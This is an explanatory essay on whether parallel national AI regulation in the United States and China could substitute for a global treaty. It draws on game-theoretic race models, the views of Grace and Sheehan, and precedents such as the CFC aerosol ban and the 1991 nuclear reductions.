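# National AI regulation in the United States and China as an alternative to a global treaty

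## What the proposal is and where it came from

Companies in the United States and China build almost all of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. One proposal for reducing the dangers of those systems is for each country to regulate the companies on its own soil, without waiting for the rest of the world to agree on common limits. Supporters present it as an alternative to a global AI treaty, or at least as something to do while there isn't one.

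These dangers cross borders easily. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced that it had built Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company would not release it to the public. Chinese officials asked for access and did not get it, according to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, a set of expert comments from June 2026. One contributor supposes that China's leaders are deeply worried that someone could use such a tool against their country. A model that helped a terrorist group make a pathogen would likewise endanger people whose governments had no authority over its developer.

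A treaty is the natural remedy for harm of this kind because it could bind every country that a dangerous model might come from. But treaties among many states are slow to make, and no higher authority enforces them. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith points out that national governments can already set and enforce rules at home, while no international body can do the same between nations. He is unsure that anyone should want a body with the necessary power. (Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes there in his own name.) Diplomacy on AI is also already splitting. In November 2023, China signed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on AI safety backed by 28 countries and the European Union. But in July 2026, Beijing launched its own World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, as Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow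 suit?* (2026) reports. Its 29 founding members include Russia and Brazil but not the US, the UK or the EU.

### Four kinds of rule-making

*Unilateral regulation* means that one country regulates whether or not the other does. China did so in 2023, when it ordered companies to register generative AI models (which produce text or images) and test them before offering them to the public. In *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, Matt Sheehan (2026) describes these requirements as far heavier than anything the US government was considering three years later. Sheehan studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research institute.

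Under *parallel regulation*, each country regulates its own developers for its own reasons and makes no binding promise to the other. In June 2026, for example, President Trump signed an order creating a programme for the government to test powerful new models thirty days before release. Both countries then had some form of pre-release testing without owing it to each other, though only China's was compulsory. The two countries can still hold talks under parallel regulation, but neither country's rules depend on a promise that the other could break.

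A *bilateral agreement* is a set of mutual commitments between the United States and China only. In late 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi jointly stated the need to keep nuclear weapons under human control, which a ChinaFile contributor cites as proof that limited deals are possible. It is a weak example because the statement did not provide for inspectors.

A *global treaty* is a binding agreement, open to all states, that sets common limits on AI development. No such treaty exists. Carlsmith lists the Chemical Weapons Convention among the precedents from other fields.

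### What the rules would govern

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Developers train one in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from a large part of the internet. In post-training, the developer trains it further on specialised data and on tasks where success earns a reward. Post-training has become the larger stage. *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, by Zilan Qian, cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training used about 5% of the combined computing power of OpenAI and Anthropic in early 2024 and would use 55% by late 2026, with pre-training falling from 67% to 7%. A rule that covers only pre-training would therefore miss most of the training.

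*Compute* is the processing power used to train and run AI models. It comes from buildings full of specialised chips, with the memory and electricity they need. Regulators are interested in compute because frontier AI needs a great deal of it and, as Carlsmith notes, it comes from a very specific supply chain, which gives governments a point of leverage. Chips and memory are the scarce parts. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian argues that it cannot turn the surplus into useful compute without the advanced chips it lacks.

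A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. The developer of an *open-weight model* publishes that file, so anyone with enough hardware can run the model and alter it, including by training away its safeguards. A developer that keeps the weights private can refuse customers or withdraw the model. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, offering it to a small set of organisations and then to 150 more. The Chinese company DeepSeek publishes its weights, and Beijing cannot recall the copies already on foreign machines by making a rule afterwards.

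In *distillation*, a developer puts many questions to another, usually stronger, model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. One ChinaFile contributor argues that Chinese laboratories get some of their capability this way. If so, slower progress at the American frontier would also slow Chinese progress to some degree.

*Chip export controls* are American restrictions on selling advanced AI chips abroad. Since October 2022, sellers have needed a licence to supply such chips to any customer in China. These controls hold back another country's developers, whereas the regulation discussed here restrains a country's own, but the two policies are often proposed together. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower AI development. In the same essay he called for tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation, so that the United States would be far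 enough ahead to slow down. Chinese state media called the essay a "Cold War script". Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, observe that the official pushback focused overwhelmingly on what Amodei wrote about China and hardly addressed the slowdown itself.

### Grace's answer to "but China"

The proposal began as a reply to the objection that slowing AI in one country would let others pull ahead. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. By 2022, people who feared that AI might kill everyone had their own version of the worry. In an essay that the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022) carried that August, the blogger Scott Alexander explained that safety advocates would mostly slow AI in the United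 States, and less careful people elsewhere would win the race. Preventing this would require coordination with the whole world, which looked hopeless because, in Katja Grace's paraphrase, "some countries are large, scary, and hard to talk to".

Grace (2022), a researcher at AI Impacts, replied that December with *Let's think about slowing down AI*, which outlines the case for parallel regulation. She thinks people picture coordination too narrowly, as a central agreement that includes every party and that every party is always tempted to break. Plenty of coordination needs no such agreement. Almost nobody eats sand, for example, though no treaty forbids it, because people know it would be bad for them. If advanced AI is as dangerous as some researchers believe, building it is a similar sort of mistake, and spreading good information would achieve much of what a treaty would. Where information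 isn't enough, stigma or "a wide crop of local regulation" might work. She argues that such regulation needs no central organiser as long as similar rules emerge in different places. They might well emerge, because any rational government should worry about losing power to automated systems whose goals it cannot verify.

Her evidence comes from other technologies. Genetic manipulation of humans could make a country more competitive, yet to her knowledge countries barely pursue it, even though they never explicitly coordinated to avoid it. In China, a person who edited the genes of babies was sent to prison.

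Grace also doubts that AI development is an arms race in the technical sense. In her toy arms race, two players each have ten units of wealth, building weapons costs one unit, and whoever ends up with more weapons takes everything the other has. Each player does better by building, whatever the other does. This changes if building by either or both players creates a 50% chance that both lose everything. If the other player doesn't build, a player can expect to lose 1 unit by building and nothing by not building. If the other player does build, a player loses 10 units by not building and can expect to lose 6 by building. Each player therefore does best to copy the other, so both can hold back if each expects the other to.

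Grace works out only the case where the chance of ruin is 50%, but her payoffs imply that building is always the better move when that chance is under 45% and never the better move when it is over 90%. She says she made the numbers up, but they show why two governments with identical interests but different estimates of the danger could behave quite differently.

The comparison with sand is also the weakest part of the essay. Unlike eating sand, AI earns money and could bring military advantage, and many people do not believe it is dangerous at all. Carlsmith, who shares much of Grace's game theory, warns that an actor who does not fear AI may rush ahead whatever the others do, and may not even want an agreement under which everybody slows. Grace grants that somebody would still have to deal with irrational people and people with unusual values. She ends undecided about whether any particular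 attempt to slow AI in the near term is wise, but objects that people had dismissed the whole idea of slowing AI without much thought.

### Sheehan's "AI safety in parallel"

Grace wrote about slowing AI down by almost any means. Others asked more narrowly what a single government could require. In *Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation*, Zach Stein-Perlman (2023) sorted rules by their effect on the speed of AI development. He thought that incident reporting and clearer liability for harms would not slow American developers, and that limits on publishing research or model weights would slow foreign developers more. He treated strong regulation of large training runs differently, and guessed that Washington should avoid slowing the leading laboratories much. Carlsmith is more hopeful about domestic rules than international ones, because a large part of what states are for is solving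 coordination problems that private companies will not solve. He adds that, without restraint between countries, restraint within one "will only go so far".

In July 2026, two months after Trump and Xi met in Beijing, *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) named the approach "AI safety in parallel". Sheehan thinks binding agreements with real force are probably out of reach for now, because the two countries are rivals and each sees AI as critical to their contest. He also thinks agreements matter less than people suppose. Even the leading scientists do not know how to keep AI safe as it grows more powerful. Until they do, it is far more important for each country to get better at building AI safely than for the two to agree to do the same things. The decisions with the most effect will therefore be domestic ones, driven by national and political self-interest.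 For the same reason, he rejects using safety as a bargaining chip. A government that tests its models only to win looser chip controls would do it half-heartedly, and would fail to keep up with a problem that changes so fast.

Sheehan still wants the two governments to talk. American researchers have worked longer on the technical side of frontier safety, and Chinese officials have run a compulsory registration and testing system for years, so each side can learn from the other. Some exchanges would also make the rival's models more capable. His rule of thumb is that if a technique made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, Americans should probably want even an adversary to adopt it. Talks are also meant to keep each side from assuming that the other has abandoned safety, and this doesn't require trust. An official's assurance that his government takes a risk "very seriously" proves little,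 but a long technical conversation tends to reveal whether the other side's representatives have thought about it.

On this view, a binding agreement is a bonus. Sheehan concedes that the approach "might well prove insufficient", depending on where the technology goes, and that the response would then have to change quickly. He does not say what it should change to or how to tell when it should change. This is a gap because, if the fallback is a treaty, negotiations have to start well before the need is obvious, and a policy that treats agreements as extras gives little reason to start them.

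### The three claims

Parallel regulation can stand in for a treaty only if three things are true.

Rules in the United States and China would cover nearly all frontier AI development today, because the two countries build the most advanced systems and American firms dominate the market for the chips those systems need. It is unclear how long that will last. Grace's notes quote the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects that two years after the leading developer can build something capable of destroying the world, five others will be able to as well. Open release of model weights would shorten that gap. Stein-Perlman adds that a laboratory might escape American rules by moving abroad, and Canada would serve that purpose as well as China.

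**China and the United States have each acted to regulate AI for their own reasons, without a promise from the other.** China began in 2021, and its first concern was to protect its censorship. The American order of June 2026 followed the alarm over Mythos. In *China is scared of AI*, Kyle Chan (2026) finds Chinese policymakers more worried about social and political disorder than about machines escaping human control, though he sees limited signs of change. Sheehan and Zhuang likewise report growing concern about frontier risks among some influential members of China's AI policy community. Governments regulate against the harms they fear, and rules that make a model give approved answers about Taiwan won't necessarily stop it from helping someone design a pathogen.

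**Regulating does not forfeit the lead.** Opponents deny this claim more often than any other in the proposal. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Derek Thompson (2026) summarizes the reasoning he often hears: America must slow down, but it cannot unless China does, and China will not, so America cannot. In May, Trump called off the first signing of his own order, saying "We're leading China" and that he wanted nothing to get in the way of that lead.

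The replies to this have changed over time, and they rest on opposite facts. In *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, Toner, Xiao and Ding (2023) argued that the United States could regulate AI without losing its lead because Chinese language models were at least two or three years behind. That gap has since shrunk to months. Sheehan now defends regulation by arguing that China largely caught up during four years under the world's most burdensome AI rules. He adds that the rules did not cause this, and that capital, researchers and computing power matter far more than policy. The rules did hold some Chinese companies back at first, as some waited months for approval and others gave up on generative AI. They also governed what companies could offer to the public, so they are weak evidence about the effects of limiting what companies could train. Alexander, who had voiced the arms-race worry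 in 2022, later supported regulation. He put the cost of safety rules at 1 to 2% of training costs at most, according to a critic's summary in Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*.

A lead can also be a reason to act. According to Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May 2026 that the two countries would set up a protocol on AI safety, and that this was possible only because the United States was ahead. Qian asked people in Washington who wanted a bigger lead before any slowdown how big it would need to be, and none of them had a clear answer.

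## When national rules can work without a treaty, according to theory

A rule that makes AI safer in one country also protects people elsewhere, who contribute nothing to it. Economists call such a benefit a public good, and they usually worry that everyone will wait for someone else to provide it. With AI, a country that waits may also pull ahead of one that regulates. Whether the United States and China can do without a treaty depends on how much each gains from its own rules compared with what it gains by waiting.

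### Why fewer parties make cooperation easier

The economist Mancur Olson gave the classic account in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). In a large group, each member receives only a small share of the benefit from its own contribution, so it tends to leave the work to others. In a small group, one member may receive so much of the benefit that it gains even if it does all the work itself. Stone, Slantchev and London later combined Olson's idea with the fact that states deal with each other repeatedly. In their model, a large leading state forms a narrow coalition of states that all contribute heavily.

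In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973), Thomas Schelling asked how small such a coalition can be if its members are to gain even when everyone else abstains. He started from ice hockey players who went without helmets, partly because many of them believed that a helmet would put them at a disadvantage. Suppose each member who acts loses *c* and gives everyone in the group, including itself, a benefit *b*. If *k* members act, each of them receives *kb* and loses *c*, so they gain once *k* is greater than *c/b*. A country will regulate alone if its *b* is greater than its *c*.

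In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Scott Barrett (1994) argued that because no third party can enforce a treaty between states, it lasts only if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. He found that such treaties do little when many countries share a resource, and that they attract many members only when cooperation adds little to what countries would achieve alone.

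In a simplified case with 100 identical countries, suppose regulating costs a country 2.5 and gives every country, itself included, a benefit of 1. If all of them regulated, each would be 97.5 better off. But an agreement would settle at three members, each 0.5 better off. If one of them left, the other two would stop regulating because their costs would exceed their benefits. In an agreement of four, each member would be 1.5 better off but could be 3 better off by leaving, because the other three would keep regulating. The agreement of three produces about 3% of the total net benefit of full cooperation. If regulating cost 79.5 instead, 80 countries would join, but full cooperation would then make each country only 20.5 better off.

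Frontier AI has only two main producers, so each would notice if the other stopped. This is an advantage over climate policy, which involves many more countries. It doesn't guarantee success, because the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known failure of cooperation in game theory, also has only two players.

### A worked example

As an illustration, suppose a safety rule cuts the adopting country's expected loss from AI by 2 and the other country's by 1. The rule costs the adopting country 1, whatever the other country does. In each cell, the first number is the United States' payoff and the second is China's, both relative to neither country regulating.

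| Rule costs 1 | China regulates | China abstains |
|---|---|---|
| **US regulates** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **US abstains** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

If China regulates, the United States gets a payoff of 2 by regulating and 1 by abstaining. If China abstains, the United States gets 1 by regulating and 0 by abstaining. China faces the same choice, so both regulate, and neither needs a promise or even much information about the other. Incident reporting may be such a rule, since Stein-Perlman thought it would not slow American developers.

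Now suppose that the rule slows developers down. This lowers a country's payoff by 3 if it regulates alone and falls behind, but by only 1 if both countries regulate. A country that does not regulate while the other does also gains from its improved position in the race. Suppose first that this gain is 0.5.

| Gain in lead of 0.5 | China regulates | China abstains |
|---|---|---|
| **US regulates** | 2, 2 | −1, 1.5 |
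| **US abstains** | 1.5, −1 | 0, 0 |

Each country now does best to copy the other, as in Grace's toy arms race. Two outcomes are stable, one where both regulate and one where neither does, and both countries prefer the first. They don't need a binding agreement to reach it, but each government will regulate only if it is more than two-thirds confident that the other will too. Talks of the kind Sheehan recommends could give them that confidence.

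With a gain in lead of 2, assurance no longer helps.

| Gain in lead of 2 | China regulates | China abstains |
|---|---|---|
| **US regulates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **US abstains** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Each country does better by abstaining, whatever the other does, so both abstain and get 0, though each would get 2 if neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and its solution is an agreement with penalties for breaking it.

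In this example, a binding agreement becomes necessary once the gain from abstaining while the other country regulates exceeds 1. A country that regulates alone is 2 worse off than if both regulated. In a pure contest, where one side wins exactly what the other loses, the gain from abstaining would also be 2, so a binding agreement would be necessary. Assurance is enough only if falling behind hurts a country more than pulling ahead helps it. That is plausible for governments that mainly fear domination by the other, and less so for governments that want to dominate.

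Two governments can also sustain regulation if they face the same choice every year, because each can threaten to drop its rule for good once the other does. Abstaining then brings 3 once and nothing afterwards, while regulating brings 2 every year. The threat works if each government values a payoff next year at more than a third of the same payoff this year. Each side must also be able to see what the other is doing, and there must be enough future rounds for the punishment to matter.

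### Two models of the race

Governments and companies can choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice for several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *µ*, and picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team scores 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team scores 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams, so at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

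Suppose that none of the *n* teams knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/*µ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than a rival's victory. It also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases in which it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = *µ*/(*en*), so the chance of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero if *µ* is at least *en*. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when *µ* is 1:

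| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everybody knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

In this model, the race is safer when there are fewer teams and less enmity between them. Knowing how close rivals are makes it more dangerous, because a leader who sees a rival close behind cuts corners on safety to stay ahead. This counts against the hope that openness between the two countries would calm the race, but the model has only one round, so no team can reward a rival's restraint later. In the model, a disaster is also never worse for a team than victory by its most hated rival, so fear of extinction cannot hold a team back.

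*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses a model of a race to examine when regulation would help. Teams compete for a small prize in each round and a large one at the end. Precautions reduce a safe team's payoff, and it moves at speed 1. An unsafe team moves at a higher speed *s*, but with probability *p* it suffers a disaster that wipes out its winnings. Outsiders may also catch an unsafe team, which then earns nothing in that round. Some teams are always safe, some never are, and some start out safe and then copy what their rival did last. Over time, teams imitate the approach that earns most.

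When the final prize is close, the outcome depends on *s*, how many times as fast unsafe teams finish, and *p*, the probability that they lose their winnings. The teams as a group do better with safety if *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*, but imitation leads them to safety only if *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*). The second threshold is higher because an unsafe team that races against a safe one takes the whole prize instead of half. If cutting corners makes a team 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are 33% and 78%.

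Regulation raises welfare only between 33% and 78%. Above 78%, teams play safe voluntarily, and below 33%, the delay harms them more than the disasters would. The upper threshold rises with more teams, because it becomes more likely that at least one of them is unsafe and wins. When the final prize is far away, teams mostly play safe anyway, and in some cases they would do better by taking more risks.

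Using the 33% figure to set policy would be a mistake because Han and colleagues measure welfare by what the racers earn. Even when the racers share the damage from a disaster, nobody outside the race loses anything. If a disaster also killed bystanders, safety would be the better choice at a much lower risk of disaster. The racers' own incentives would stay the same, so regulation would be useful over a much wider range of risks.

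### Two-country models from 2025 and 2026

More recent work models governments instead of teams. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, models two countries racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Each country chooses between a baseline pace and a faster one that neglects risk. The winner receives a payoff of *A* and the loser *B*. If only one country accelerates, the other still wins with some probability *x* below one half. If either accelerates, the added danger reduces both countries' payoffs by *c*.

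Accelerating alone is therefore worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). With *A* at 10, *B* at 2 and *x* at 0.25, that comes to 2. If *c* is below 2, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is above 2, they are in the situation shown in the second table above, where restraint is stable as long as each country expects the other to restrain itself.

In this model, a country never benefits from holding back alone. Once China accelerates, both countries bear the full cost *c*, even if the more careful United States reaches AGI first. American restraint then makes losing more likely without improving safety. Much of the disagreement about national rules is over the assumption that one country's acceleration imposes the full cost on both.

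Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assume instead that only the winner's precautions matter. Their two states race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly everything of economic value. A state that races and wins loses control of its AI 15% of the time, a figure they base on surveys of researchers. A state that pauses and wins anyway is safe. They work out how costly a loss of control must be, compared with the value of a safe win, before a state prefers to pause. If the winner takes everything, their formulas give these thresholds:

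| Position of the state | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Even race | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Even race, with more uncertainty about who would win | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Leader with an 88% chance of winning an equal race | Always | 1.4 |
| Laggard in the same race | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Suppose both governments think losing control would be five times as bad as a safe win would be good. In the first row, each would pause if it trusted the other to pause, but not otherwise. If one has the clear lead described in the last two rows, trust is unnecessary, because the leader pauses regardless and the laggard's best reply is to pause too. If both thought losing control would be only twice as bad as a safe win would be good, the leader would still pause, but the laggard would keep racing to overtake it. A lead can therefore make parallel regulation possible, provided that the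 country behind also fears losing control enough.

The paper is a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence. Its main weakness is the assumption that both states consider losing control of AI equally bad. Chan found that Chinese policymakers worry more about disorder than about machines escaping human control, so the two states' views probably differ.

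*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. If the loser gets almost nothing and a catastrophe strikes both sides equally, the harm from a catastrophe counts equally against deploying and waiting, so it cancels out. A worse catastrophe therefore deters no one and only widens the range of cases in which players deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so. Tan concludes that even a smaller disaster that served as a warning would not stop the race.

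This is closer to RAND's model than it seems. Tan assumes that the race is under way and that the rival will accelerate, and in RAND's model a country facing such a rival should accelerate too, however large *c* is. The two papers differ on whether there is still time to change what the rival does. Tan proposes making developers liable for the harm they cause and having winners share the prize. Governments can impose both on their own companies, but there is no one who can make governments themselves liable.

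Some models predict a race because they leave out the risk of catastrophe. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), for instance, defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. The formula has no term for catastrophe, so a country that pauses alone loses security by definition. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) modeled the United States and China in a series of games. In the simplest, the countries end up sabotaging each other. Repeated play, powerful new weapons and the option of a first strike all made the outcome worse, and cooperation became possible only once he added existential and systemic risks that build up over time.

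Most of these games also assume that one side's choice doesn't affect the other's attitude. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) objects that racing makes the opponent more likely to race. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) suggests that one country could use this link by credibly committing to restraint if the other shows restraint too. Congress could make such a commitment without a treaty by passing a law that takes effect once China has a comparable one, which would remove the risk of regulating alone. This would work for the costly rule where abstaining brings a small gain in lead, but not for the one where it brings a large gain, because China would then prefer to abstain even after the American rule came into force.

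*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives the most detailed treatment of pacing, or deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities. It models two companies, but Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Each company can change how fast it develops AI at any time. Safety research advances steadily, at a fraction *g* of the top speed of AI development. When the more capable company gets ahead of safety research, both companies face a risk of disaster, which grows as the gap widens.

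Two equally advanced companies do better by pacing than by racing if the effective risk of disaster exceeds the profit growth they give up. If racing would raise both companies' profits by 20% a year and safety research moves half as fast as AI, the break-even point is a 10% annual risk. Without a regulator, rivals race when the risk is low, either racing or pacing can last when it is intermediate, and only pacing can last when it is high. If one company is behind, it races to catch up, while the leader pauses once it is far enough ahead of safety research.

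Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, so a government could help by funding it, without restricting anyone. Secrecy makes pacing harder because a company that can hide a new model for a while can build a bigger lead before its rival responds, which makes cheating more tempting. Armstrong and colleagues found the opposite, but in their analysis each team chooses once and can't react to the others. For governments that can still change their rules, transparency about what the laboratories have already built seems more useful than secrecy.

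### Leakage, lax rules and rules that spread

A national rule achieves less if the dangerous activity it prevents at home is replaced by activity abroad, which is called leakage. If a rule removes 100 units of dangerous activity at home and 30 units appear abroad as a result, leakage is 30%. Leakage can happen when laboratories, researchers or investment move abroad, or when customers switch to foreign suppliers. It can exceed 100% if the activity is more dangerous abroad. It can also be negative, meaning that the rule reduces dangerous activity abroad too, if foreign developers depend on distilling the leader's models.

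Leakage could make even the cheap rule in the first table above a net loss for a country that regulates alone. The rule is worth 2 to the country that adopts it and costs 1, so that country comes out ahead only if leakage stays below 50%. Above that, it gains only if the other country regulates too. Measurements from other industries give some idea of how large leakage tends to be, though AI may differ from all of them.

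Governments can also respond to each other by loosening their rules. The fear of losing companies or a lead can cause this even if no company moves. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a cycle in which politicians who see AI as an arms race deregulate at home and engage only weakly abroad, while claiming to support "responsible AI". Domestic law can restrain such a race among a country's own companies, as Carlsmith pointed out, but not between the two countries.

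Strict rules sometimes spread from one place to others. In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel described the California effect. California set stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the United States, carmakers met them to keep selling there, and other states then found it easier to adopt similar limits. The legal scholar Anu Bradford later described a Brussels effect, in which companies follow European Union rules worldwide without any treaty. She thinks it depends on a large market, a regulator with the capacity and the will to be strict, and rules aimed at something that can't move away, such as consumers. It must also be cheaper for companies to make one product for all markets than a separate version for each.

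These conditions suggest that a national AI rule should cover every model sold in the country, wherever the developer trained it, because a company could avoid a rule based on training location by training elsewhere. Bradford's point about separate versions applies to some AI safety measures but not others. Developers can easily add or remove a filter for each country, but tests and precautions during training protect every user of the model.

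Companies can also give up the market. McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, note that many AI companies had declined to release models to European consumers. Neither effect reaches a developer with no interest in selling abroad, such as one working for its own country's military.

### The case for a global treaty

Treaty advocates have a strong reply, which is that a single unregulated developer anywhere might be enough to cause a catastrophe. If so, regulating almost every developer is much less effective than regulating all of them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 count of 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of whose operators dismissed safety concerns. Most of these programmes were probably far from the frontier, though some may reach it later.

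Suppose ten developers each have an independent 5% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does so this year is 40%. Rules that made nine of them perfectly safe would reduce that to 5%, but over twenty years the remaining developer would still have a 64% chance of causing a catastrophe. National rules in the right countries could therefore remove most of the immediate danger and still fail in the long run, unless people used the time this gained to find better protection.

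A treaty among willing states leaves the same gap. If the tenth developer works in a country that refuses to sign, the risk is still 64%. McBride and Thierer write that safety agreements "will never bind illiberal nations", and point out that China refused to sign even a non-binding document on military AI. They also doubt that states would give inspectors the access to models, data and code that monitoring requires. A bilateral agreement would have the same problem, but national rules would avoid it.

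They conclude from this that the United States should accept no binding international limits and should try to stay ahead. This is not an argument against national rules, because a rule that does a country more good than harm at home, as in the first table, is worth adopting even if another country refuses to adopt it.

A treaty can bring in states that would regulate only if others were bound too. It can also put pressure on states that would rather stay out. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that a climate treaty has to enforce participation as well as compliance, perhaps through trade restrictions. In AI, the obvious sanction would be to cut off the supply of advanced chips. The few countries that control this supply could do so without a treaty, but Barrett warns that trade restrictions strong enough to work may lack credibility and legitimacy.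 A treaty with wide membership could make a chip embargo look less like one power's attempt to hold back its rival.

Barrett preferred to break up the climate problem into separate but linked agreements for individual gases. The same approach could work for AI. Each country would immediately adopt the rules that are worth having even if it acts alone. The two governments would negotiate only over the rules that neither will adopt alone, and would bring in other countries as they came close to building the most advanced AI systems.

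## What other technologies show about national rules without a treaty

Governments have restricted other dangerous technologies without binding promises from other countries, and rivals have sometimes followed. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, banned most ozone-depleting aerosol sprays in 1978 and withdrew thousands of nuclear weapons in 1991. China made it a crime in 2021 to implant gene-edited embryos. These cases illustrate how national restraint can succeed or fail, but they cannot establish how often it succeeds, because people tend to forget the rules that other countries ignored.

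### The aerosol ban and the Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers once used in spray cans, refrigerators, foams and cleaning solvents. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. They do the same damage wherever someone releases them, so a ban in one country benefits all the others.

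Americans began to give up CFC sprays before the law required it. Emissions from aerosols fell from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977, according to a press release from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978). In March 1978, three federal agencies ordered an end to most of the remaining uses of CFCs in sprays. According to EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (1993), the ban cut CFC use in aerosols by about 95%, which eliminated nearly half of all American CFC consumption. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, Sunstein (2007) judges that acting alone on ozone was worthwhile for the United States.

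Sweden, Canada, Norway and Denmark also banned CFC sprays. The European Economic Community, the forerunner of the EU, set some limits in 1980 (Today in Conservation, *Sweden Bans CFCs in Aerosols (1978)*, 2018). But European governments rejected an American-style ban, and their producers went on selling CFCs for sprays. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) estimates that American manufacturers lost 20% of the world market. Most of that loss probably came from lower American demand rather than production moving abroad, because CFCs were expensive to ship and factories stood near their customers.

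The ban fell short largely because it covered one use of CFCs instead of the chemicals themselves, and Americans kept buying more of them in refrigerators, foams and solvents. By 1985, the country was using more CFCs than before 1974. The EPA proposed in 1980 to regulate the other uses, but new studies then lowered the predicted ozone loss from 10–15% to 2–4%, and the Reagan administration had little interest in going further. An AI rule that covered only pre-training could fail in the same way.

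In September 1987, the United States and 22 other countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their production of the main CFCs by 1998. Later amendments ended nearly all production in industrialised countries by 1996.

The national bans probably made this treaty easier to reach. Countries that had already banned aerosols pushed for strict worldwide limits, according to Capital Chemist. American companies came to support international limits partly because they feared new domestic rules that their foreign competitors would escape, according to Hammitt (2009), in *The Successful International Response to Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*. DuPont, the largest producer, also saw a chance to profit from substitutes, which would sell for five to ten times the price of CFCs, but only if governments stopped customers from buying CFCs. The company endorsed international limits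 in September 1986.

The effect of the bans is hard to separate from that of the ozone hole, which British scientists discovered over Antarctica in 1985 and which alarmed the public. The Protocol also put countries that had acted early at a disadvantage. It required equal percentage cuts from 1986 levels, and Hammitt points out that Europe could make some of its cuts cheaply by giving up aerosols, which the United States had already done. A government that expects an AI treaty to work this way has a reason to delay regulation, unless the negotiators agree to give credit for earlier restraint.

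As with CFCs, a few companies make AI, and regulators can monitor its production more easily than its use. But CFC sprays had no military value, and an AI developer that must slow down, unlike a CFC maker, has no obvious substitute to sell at a higher price. The nine years between the American ban and the Protocol would also be a very long wait in AI. Nine years before Anthropic announced Mythos, OpenAI had not yet released the first GPT model, the predecessor of ChatGPT.

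### The nuclear reductions of 1991

Rivals have also cut weapons without a treaty. In August 1991, coup plotters detained the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, for three days, and President George H. W. Bush began to worry about who controlled the Soviet nuclear arsenal. On 27 September, Bush announced that the United States would scrap its ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons, which are short-range arms meant for the battlefield, and take tactical nuclear weapons off its surface ships and attack submarines. He invited Moscow to do the same but said he would go ahead regardless. Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, confirmed and extended them in January 1992.

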